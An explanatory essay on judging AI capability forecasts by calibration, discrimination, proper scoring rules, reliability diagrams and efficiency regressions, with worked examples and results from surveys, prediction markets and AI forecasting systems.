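# Evaluating the calibration and informativeness of AI capability forecasts

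## What counts as a forecast of AI capabilities, and when can it be checked?

A forecast of AI capabilities is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or about what will happen because they can do it. Such forecasts come from AI companies, survey panels, forecasting tournaments, betting markets and AI systems themselves. Governments and investors use them to decide what to prepare for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that in 2020 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human work) around 2070. By early 2026 they expected it around 2033. Forecasters ought to change their minds when they learn something, so the shift doesn't show that the earlier forecasts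 were bad, but it does raise the question of how to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

We can check forecasts by comparing them with what happened, but this is easy to do badly. Someone who gave an event an 85% chance may have been right to do so even if the event didn't happen. Weather forecasters have long experience with this problem because they can issue a probability every day and learn the outcome the next, so a weather example is the simplest way to introduce the vocabulary.

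### The main terms

In an invented town, it rains on 30 days out of 100. Every evening, three forecasters give a probability of rain for the next day. Ana always says 30%. Ben says 90% on 20 evenings and 15% on the other 80. It rains after 18 of his 90% evenings and 12 of his 15% evenings. Cora also says 90% on 20 evenings and 15% on 80, but she chooses the evenings at random.

**Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana and Ben are perfectly calibrated, but Cora is not, because rain follows only about 6 of the 20 evenings when she is confident it will.

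**Discrimination** is the extent to which events that happen get higher probabilities than events that do not. Ana's forecasts have none, because she gives wet and dry days the same probabilities, while Ben's have a good deal. If Ben halved all his probabilities, they would still separate wet days from dry ones just as well, but they would no longer be calibrated.

**Sharpness** is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. Ben's and Cora's forecasts are equally sharp, so a forecaster gets no credit for sharpness alone.

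**Informativeness** is how much a forecast improves on a baseline forecast, a simple rule used for comparison. Against the rule "30% every day", Ana adds nothing and Ben adds a lot. How informative a forecast looks depends on the rule chosen. When AI test scores are climbing every year, almost any forecaster can beat "no change", but beating "the trend continues" takes some knowledge beyond the past scores.

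**Bias** is a tendency to err in one direction. If Ben halves his numbers, he expects too little rain. Similarly, an AI forecaster might habitually expect progress later than it happens.

**Efficiency** means that nothing known at the time of the forecast predicts its error. Suppose the barometer had fallen before 20 of the 80 evenings for which Ben forecast a 15% chance of rain, and that it rained on 10 of those 20 evenings but only 2 of the other 60. Ben's forecasts were calibrated, since it rained on 12 of the 80 evenings, or 15%. But they were inefficient, because he could have used the barometer to predict their errors.

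### Benchmarks and the task time horizon

Many short-term forecasts about AI concern a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring method. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A benchmark gives forecasters a specific number to predict, but it can become less useful as scores rise. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best models' scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to those of human experts, and then bunched together. Sarma and colleagues add that a high score may come from test questions in the training data or from tuning to the test. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly but misjudge the ability it is meant to measure.

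The task time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, replaces the percentage with a length of time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Human experts first do the tasks to establish how long each one takes. An AI model then attempts them, and the evaluators fit a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

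### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast gives a probability that a yes/no event will happen. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% probability that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. One such forecast tests very little, because an event given an 85% probability should still fail to happen about one time in seven. With several dozen such forecasts from the same person, one can check calibration and discrimination directly.

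Other forecasters give a number, sometimes with an interval around it. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025, and they could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, and that 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained the outcome. Comparing the median with the outcome gives the size and direction of the error. Comparing 76.5% with the intended 80% gives some evidence of whether people knew how uncertain to be, but all 132 intervals concern the same outcome, so a surprising result would have made most of them miss.

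A full distribution spreads probability over every possible result. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked AI experts how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies. On average they put 35% on the level of electricity, 24% on the level of agriculture and 11% on the level of the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for lower levels. A full distribution allows the most testing because it shows how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened and to similar outcomes. Two people can share a best guess but give very different probabilities to the top level. The drawback of this question is that someone will have to decide in 2040 which level AI has reached.

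Forecasts of when a capability will arrive get the most attention. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A date forecast is equivalent to a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each year, and the early years mostly test forecasters who expect AGI soon. If 2030 passes without AGI, that does little to support a forecast with a median of 2050.

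Other claims have no numbers except perhaps a year. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes each edition with predictions. One of the nine open predictions in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." With an agreed definition of AGI, this prediction could be judged true or false, but its calibration could not be assessed because it gives no probability.

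### Who makes the forecasts

AI developers see their own systems before anyone else does, but they also raise money based on expectations. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Sarma and colleagues quote this forecast and warn that the firms that invest the most often have the boldest timelines, so their spending does not independently confirm those timelines.

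In an expert panel, many specialists answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers every month. The long-running AI Impacts survey contacts a larger group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, for the fourth round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

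Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record and need no expertise in AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one way to qualify is high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament of geopolitical questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. (The time between a forecast and the date it is about is its lead time.) This skill may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

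Crowd forecasts and prediction markets rely on whoever chooses to take part. Metaculus scores its users and combines their forecasts. On a market such as Kalshi, people bet money, and others read the price as a probability. A crowd's forecast also depends on how the individual forecasts are combined. For the AI Digest survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the crowd's forecast as the median of the individual medians, which leaves out how unsure each person was.

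Trend models use a formula to make forecasts, but choosing the inputs can take a good deal of judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a small trend model for the arrival of an automated coder, which assumes that the speedup programmers get from AI, minus one, grows exponentially. The model needs a value for today's speedup. One forecaster's median is 2x, but the evidence he considers ranges from 1.04x in a METR study to an average of 4x in a survey inside Anthropic.

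AI systems are the newest kind of forecaster, and in September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on events of many kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates them as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions, but not yet on conditional ones (such as "if this law passes, what follows?"). An AI system can also forecast its own performance or behaviour, which is called a self-forecast.

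### What a checkable forecast needs

A forecast needs a date by which it can be judged. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Without the deadline, the report could have counted the prediction as a success then.

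A forecast needs a settlement rule, which fixes who decides the outcome and from what source. A question is settled once somebody has determined its outcome under that rule, and a surprising number of AI questions are hard to settle. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI deleted the category and the question lapsed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it, so the answer to a question about the best time horizon at year's end depends partly on which models METR has measured by then. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the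 survey closed, but on problems from a single calendar quarter. The problems change, and later sets may be harder.

A forecast can depend more on how the event is worded than on what the forecaster knows. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

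The record of a forecast must also be impossible to edit. The scenario *AI 2027* included a graph of predicted time horizons, published in April 2025, that was later found to contain an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that METR's 80% horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's model and 0.66 times the pace on the graph. The project deserves credit for disclosing both figures, but the prediction was either on schedule or much too fast, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

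To judge a forecast, we also need to know what information was available when it was made. The AI Digest survey was already open when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project therefore ranks the 138 people who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after it. A milder version of this problem affected the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which made the question far easier for anyone who answered after that. Publication dates can also mislead, since the AI Impacts results came out in September 2026 but the respondents had answered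 in December 2024.

The remaining requirement is a probability.

### Sixty-nine predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) grades 69 predictions from its 2018 to 2025 editions and counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The report publishes a reason for every verdict, while few commentators on AI check their own predictions at all.

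They grade their own predictions, though, and some of the grades are generous. In 2023 they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips. They promise never to edit the original wording, but according to a note on the scorecard, the next year's slides broadened this prediction to "acquires or builds", and it is counted as a hit. They also count as a hit the prediction that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI system. The paper passed a workshop's review threshold but was then withdrawn under a protocol agreed in advance. They graded a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026 as partial before the November vote had taken place.

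Even if every verdict is fair, the record is compatible with almost any degree of calibration. If the forecasters privately gave each of the 69 predictions a 50% chance, they should have expected 34 or 35 full hits, and 33 is very close. If they gave each one 90%, they should have expected 62 and were badly overconfident. If they gave 35 of the predictions 80% and the other 34 15%, they should again have expected about 33. They may then have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones well or not at all, depending on which predictions came true.

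The hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen in a given year. That is fair for a prediction that a particular acquisition will collapse, for example. But several of the hits predicted that little would change, such as that challengers would make no real dent in NVIDIA's position, or that global AI governance would hardly get beyond voluntary commitments. Outsiders also cannot tell afterwards how hard the predictions were. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) remarked that the 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", citing the prediction that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. A year later, State of AI Report listed that prediction as a miss, in a year when 2 of its 10 predictions were hits.

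## How are calibration and informativeness measured?

We can score a forecast that includes a probability using a scoring rule, a formula that turns the probability and the outcome into a number. A forecaster's score is the average of that number over many settled questions. The choice of formula matters because some natural-looking formulas give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe.

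### The Brier score and why it is proper

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the stated probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the average of

(p − y)²

over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number, and some authors still use it.)

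The Brier score squares forecast errors because averaging the unsquared errors would reward exaggeration. In an interview, Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, the psychologist Michael Gilead explains the score with a tennis example that leaves out the squaring, which is a fine simplification for newspaper readers. If someone gives a player a 60% chance of winning the US Open and he wins, the forecast was off by 40 points. Suppose a forecaster scored this way believes the player's chance is 60%. If she says 60%, her expected error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points. If she says 100%, her expected error is only 40 points.

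Under the Brier score she does best by being honest, and the proof is short. Let b be the probability she believes and p the one she reports. Her score will be (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b, so her expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

Her report doesn't affect b(1 − b). The other part, (p − b)², is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The proof treats b as fixed, so it fails if announcing the forecast changes the chance of the event.

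### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. This rule is also proper, because the expected score, b log p + (1 − b) log(1 − p), has a slope proportional to b/p − (1 − b)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = b.

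The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for someone who said 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties for the same mistakes are 6.6 and 3.3 bits, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. The blogger accelxr points out in *Automated Oracle*, a survey of AI forecasting systems, that a single 99% mistake can dominate the whole score. A cautious forecaster with only a few questions may therefore hedge towards 50%. This can happen even though the rule is proper, because properness only concerns the expected score.

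The logarithmic score's severity is useful for rare dangers, though. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% loses an average of 0.0016 Brier points compared with saying 1%. She would lose as much by saying 54% for a fair coin. Anyone deciding how much to spend on protection would consider the 5% forecast a much worse mistake, and the logarithmic score penalizes it nearly eight times as heavily.

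Both rules stop being proper if we only score the events that happened. accelxr reports a study in which PaLM 2, an older Google language model, had a Brier score of 0.050 on questions where the answer turned out to be no and 0.341 where it was yes. accelxr concludes that the model was mostly guessing "probably not". That may be right, but the two scores aren't enough to show it. A forecaster who honestly gives 20% to events that each have a 20% chance will score 0.04 on those that don't happen and 0.64 on those that do. A forecaster who says 90% every time will look far better on the events that happened. People make the same mistake when they judge AI forecasters by the breakthroughs that occurred and leave out predicted breakthroughs that nobody achieved.

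### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A single average doesn't show whether a forecaster's problem is calibration or discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster answers twenty questions. She assigns a probability of 80% to ten of the events, and six of them happen. She assigns 20% to the other ten, and one happens. Her squared errors add up to 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.8 for the 80% forecasts and 1 × 0.64 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.0 for the 20% forecasts. Dividing the total of 3.8 by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.19.

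Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability she gave and how often the events happened, averaged over the questions. The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 for half of her questions and 0.2 − 0.1 for the other half, so her calibration error is ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.025.

Discrimination compares how often the events happened in each group with how often they happened overall, which was seven in twenty, or 35%. The result is ½ × (0.6 − 0.35)² + ½ × (0.1 − 0.35)² = 0.0625. Murphy called this term "resolution".

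Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, here 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. It depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

The calibration error minus the discrimination plus the uncertainty is 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.19, as before. The decomposition follows from the same algebra that proved the Brier score proper. In a group where the forecaster says p and a fraction f of the events happen, her average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over all questions, (p − f)² is the calibration error. The average of f(1 − f) is the uncertainty minus the discrimination, which is the spread of the group frequencies around the overall frequency.

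A forecaster who says 35% for all twenty questions is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.2275, which is worse than the other forecaster's 0.19. The table compares these two with the weather forecasters from the invented town, where it rained on 30% of days. Ana always said 30%. Ben said either 90% or 15%, and it rained about that often on the days he gave each number. Cora used the same numbers as Ben but assigned them to evenings at random.

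| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.19 |
| Always 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cora | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Cora does worse than someone who says 50% every evening.

Uncertainty depends on the questions, so we can't compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI systems to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on them. accelxr gives a score of about 0.096 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters that regularly adds new questions. We can't tell from these scores who is better. About 29% of the answers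 in Bosse and colleagues' set were yes, so its uncertainty is 0.207. On a set where only 5% of the answers were yes, someone could get a better score than both, 0.0475, by forecasting 5% every time.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most forecasters use dozens of different probabilities, so to check their calibration we have to group similar forecasts into bins. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the fraction of those events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, a blog analysis of Metaculus, uses bins five percentage points wide. It finds that the crowd gave probabilities that were too high for very unlikely events and too low for nearly certain ones. The crowd's points on a reliability diagram would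 lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, so it should have been more confident.

An overconfident forecaster shows the opposite pattern. The forecaster with twenty questions fits neither pattern, because both of her points are below the diagonal. Events she gave 80% happened 60% of the time, and events she gave 20% happened 10% of the time. She expected ten events in total and got seven. Her problem is bias, and she would improve by lowering all her probabilities, which we couldn't tell from her calibration error alone.

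Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average unsquared distance between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For this forecaster it is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15. AI researchers often report it, but it depends a good deal on the choice of bins. With one bin for Cora's 90% forecasts and another for her 15% forecasts, her expected calibration error is 0.24. With a single bin, it is zero, because her average forecast is 30% and it rained on 30% of days.

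Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since each one contains few forecasts and luck alone moves the points away from the diagonal. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% ten times, the observed frequency will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. If she says it a thousand times, the average difference is about one percentage point. So two papers may report different calibration errors only because they used different bins or numbers of questions.

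Luck also affects Murphy's calibration error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 80% ten times and 20% ten times would, on average, have a calibration error of 0.016, so the 0.025 in the example is only weak evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Bosse and colleagues make a similar point about how many questions it takes to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%.

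Expected calibration error also doesn't measure discrimination. accelxr gives the example of a model that predicts 50% on everything and has "perfect calibration and zero usefulness". The model is perfectly calibrated only if half of the events happen. On the twenty questions above, it would be off by 15 points.

### Scores for numeric forecasts

Suppose the question is what the best score on some benchmark will be at the end of the year, and forecasters answer with a full distribution. For any threshold z, the distribution implies a probability F(z) that the result will be z or lower. We could therefore turn the forecast into a yes/no forecast for every possible threshold and compute the Brier score of each. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds all of these up:

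CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

Here x is the actual result, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the result is at or below the threshold z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is proper because an honest forecaster gets the best expected score at each threshold. It has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute difference between that number and the result.

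The table gives the CRPS of three forecasts for two possible results.

| Forecast | Result is 40 | Result is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Spread evenly from 30 to 50 | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Spread evenly from 20 to 80 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

A forecaster who is confident the result will be close to 40 should use a narrow range. If she thinks 40 and 60 are equally likely, the wide range has the best expected score of the three.

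The logarithmic score also works for numeric forecasts, using the height of the forecast distribution at the actual result. It ignores how far the result is from the rest of the distribution, so a forecaster who spread all her probability evenly between 30 and 50 gets minus infinity whether the result is 51 or 90. Her CRPS would be 7.7 for 51 and 46.7 for 90. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as METR's task time horizon, it makes sense to score forecasts of the quantity's logarithm. Otherwise a two-hour error counts the same when the horizon is one hour as when it is thirty.

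We can check the calibration of numeric forecasts by finding where each result fell in the forecaster's distribution. If she gave a 90% probability to results lower than the actual one, the result was at her 90th percentile. This number is called the probability integral transform. If she is calibrated, results should fall in each tenth of the percentile range equally often, so a histogram of the percentiles over many questions should be roughly flat. If her distributions are too narrow, too many results fall near the ends and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If she consistently underestimates AI scores, the bars get taller towards the right.

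*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites retrospective reviews that found many expert forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies were seriously overconfident, with results falling outside the stated ranges too often.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecaster can have a flat histogram without being useful. Ana would have one if she predicted the amount of rain by giving the town's long-run distribution every evening. In 2007, the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed a principle that addresses this problem: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Under this principle, we should prefer the calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are most concentrated.

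Murphy's decomposition explains why this works for yes/no questions. When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the frequency in each group equals her stated probability, so her discrimination is how far her forecasts spread around the overall frequency. If she moves them closer to 0% and 100% and stays calibrated, her Brier score must improve. Ben scores better than Ana for this reason. Cora is as sharp as Ben, but the principle excludes her because she isn't calibrated.

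Nobody is perfectly calibrated in practice, and I'd be wary of applying the condition too strictly, because the forecaster with twenty questions fails it and still beats the one who always says 35%.

Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If we knew from earlier questions that events happen 60% of the time when she says 80%, and 10% of the time when she says 20%, we could correct her forecasts and lower her Brier score from 0.19 to 0.165. accelxr describes a common method, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to a forecaster's settled questions and uses it to adjust new forecasts. At best, such a curve would change all of Cora's forecasts to 30%. That would improve her score from 0.30 to 0.21, the same as Ana's, but she would still have no discrimination, because her forecasts contain no information about the weather.

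### Comparing a forecaster with a baseline

A skill score measures informativeness as the proportional improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Against "always 35%", the forecaster with twenty questions has a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.2275, or 16%. Against "always 50%", her skill is 24%. The 35% baseline benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that seven of the twenty events would happen. A fairer baseline uses only what people knew at the time. For example, according to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus settle as yes, and against "always 30%" her skill is 17%.

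A forecaster who always said 29% would have scored about 0.207 on Bosse and colleagues' questions. Skill, the percentage improvement on that score, was about 35% for Gemini 3 Pro (which scored 0.134), 28% for GPT-5 (0.149) and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.179).

The logarithmic score measures informativeness more directly. Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's gives the number of bits of information she adds. One bit means that she gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the baseline did. The forecaster with twenty questions averages −0.822 bits and "always 35%" averages −0.934, so she adds 0.112 bits per question. Over twenty questions this comes to 2.24 bits, so she gave the actual series of outcomes 4.7 times the probability that the baseline did. With corrected probabilities of 60% and 10% she would have added 0.214 bits per question, so she lost almost half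 of her information through miscalibration.

A market price is a much harder baseline to beat than a fixed percentage, because it already reflects what traders know. *The copier line* uses this baseline to test the entries on ForecastBench, with 423,396 settled market forecasts. Of the 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Some AI systems receive the market price before they answer. A system that copies it will have a good Brier score and high skill against a fixed percentage, but it adds nothing for someone who can look up the price.

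Even a forecaster with negative skill can be informative. accelxr reports results for the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, so its skill against the market was about −14%. But a combination of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not, provided that nobody used the same questions to choose the combination's weights. A skill score measures whether a forecaster could replace the baseline, so we have to test the combination to find out whether the forecaster adds information to the baseline.

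### A million settled forecasts

In October 2026, Gilead and his colleagues at Tel Aviv University published an unusually large test of calibration in PNAS. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve domains, with lead times from a few hours to several years.

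Overall, calibration was very good. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarises the result as events with a forecast of p% happening about p% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't show how informative the platforms are, since Ben beats Ana even though both are perfectly calibrated. We also need the platforms' discrimination or their skill against a baseline. In the Globes interview, Gilead says that the platforms' average Brier score was clearly better than a coin toss and that they also did well against other benchmarks. The coin toss is a weak baseline, because always forecasting the overall frequency also beats it unless exactly half of the events happen.

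NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's term, when most of the relevant information had yet to arrive. The early calibration rules out the possibility that the platforms look calibrated only because prices move to 0% or 100% shortly before the outcome. The forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't (discrimination, in Murphy's terms).

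Despite the good average, the platforms' probabilities were systematically too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Globes reports that security events to which the market gave a 75% probability happened only about 63% of the time. On questions of war and peace, people were more accurate about bad events than good ones. Gilead suspects that their desire for peace affects their judgement even when they have money at stake.

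Pooling the data can hide a bias of this size. According to Gilead, 80% of the questions were about sports or economics. Suppose that a badly calibrated domain supplies 5% of the forecasts made at 75%, that its events happen 63% of the time, and that the other forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The pooled frequency would then be 74.4%, and the 0.6-point gap would be too small to notice on a reliability diagram.

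The preprint *The knowability of the future* concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok quotes, makes the more modest claim that the platforms' forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty, and it mentions the errors in "highly consequential areas". This claim fits the evidence better, because good calibration on a million mostly sporting and economic questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on any particular subject.

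Technology is one of the study's twelve domains, but neither the abstract nor the press accounts give a separate result for AI, and the technology result may not apply to it. The platforms expected too many technology events, whereas Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress. Both could be true if, for example, the technology questions are largely about product launches and company deadlines, which often slip, while benchmark scores rise faster than people expect. AI questions may also attract fewer traders than questions about football matches or interest-rate decisions. accelxr notes that more than half of Manifold's questions have fewer than twelve forecasters, and Gilead warns that prices in small markets are easy to manipulate. A reliability diagram for AI questions alone, with benchmark scores and product launches plotted separately, would be a better guide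 to calibration on AI than the pooled result.

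## How can one tell whether a forecaster used the information available?

A calibrated forecaster can still fail to use available information, as Ben did in the invented town when he ignored the barometer. Economists have looked for this failure since the 1960s. They have many forecasts to check because banks and governments repeatedly forecast the same quantities, and the outcomes are known soon afterwards.

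Their tests of efficiency share one condition. If A is the outcome and P is the forecast, an efficient forecaster's error averages zero whatever she knew at the time:

E[A − P | anything known when she made the forecast] = 0

Nobody can check a forecast against everything known when it was made, so each test takes some of that information and measures whether it is related to the forecast error. A forecaster can pass and still have ignored other information, and one who fails may have had a motive other than accuracy, such as pleasing a boss who minds predicted dates that are too late more than ones that are too early.

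### Regressing the outcome on the forecast

The simplest known thing to try is the forecast itself. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line to pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

A = α + βP + v

The term v is the part of the outcome that the line doesn't explain. A good forecaster should have α = 0 and β = 1, and the test checks both at once. If β is 1 and α is 5, her forecasts are five points too low on average. She exaggerates the differences between outcomes if β is below 1 and understates them if β is above 1.

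In an invented example, a forecaster predicts how many percentage points the best score on each of five benchmarks will gain over the next year. All five scores start near 30%.

| Benchmark | Gain last year | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 25 | 38 | 13 |

The average forecast is 15 and the average outcome is 24. To get the slope, we multiply each forecast's distance from 15 by the matching outcome's distance from 24, add up the products (350), and divide by the sum of the squared forecast distances (250). The line is A = 3 + 1.4P.

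If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an efficient forecaster would get a line this far from α = 0 and β = 1 less than 2% of the time. The bias is clear, since she was nine points too low on average (p < 0.01). The slope alone is not clearly different from 1 (p = 0.14). Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + residual variance

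Here that is 95 = 81 + 8 + 6. Raising every forecast by nine points would have removed most of the error, although she could only have known to do this from earlier years.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to business forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963, and most sets failed, mainly because they were too low. In one set, the forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion and the outcomes averaged $296.4 billion. Bias made up 76% of the squared error, yet the forecasts accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outcomes. Both series were growing steadily, so they would have correlated closely even if the forecaster had known little more than that spending was growing. AI benchmark scores also tend to rise, so a high correlation between predicted and actual scores is equally weak evidence of skill. This is a good reason to forecast gains, as in the example,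 rather than levels.

### Predicting the error from a known fact

We can also regress the error on some fact x that was public when the forecaster made her forecast:

A − P = α + γx + v

If she used x properly, γ is zero. In the example, let x be a benchmark's gain last year. The fitted line is 3 + 0.5x, and its slope is clearly above zero (p = 0.01). For every additional ten points a benchmark gained last year, her forecast was too low by another five points on average. The regression of outcomes on forecasts did not clearly show this because it did not include x.

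For real AI forecasts, x could be the recent growth in a score, the computing power companies have already ordered, or a result published while a survey was open. For example, METR published a new record time horizon three days before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed. If the last panellists to answer ignored this result, the record should predict their errors.

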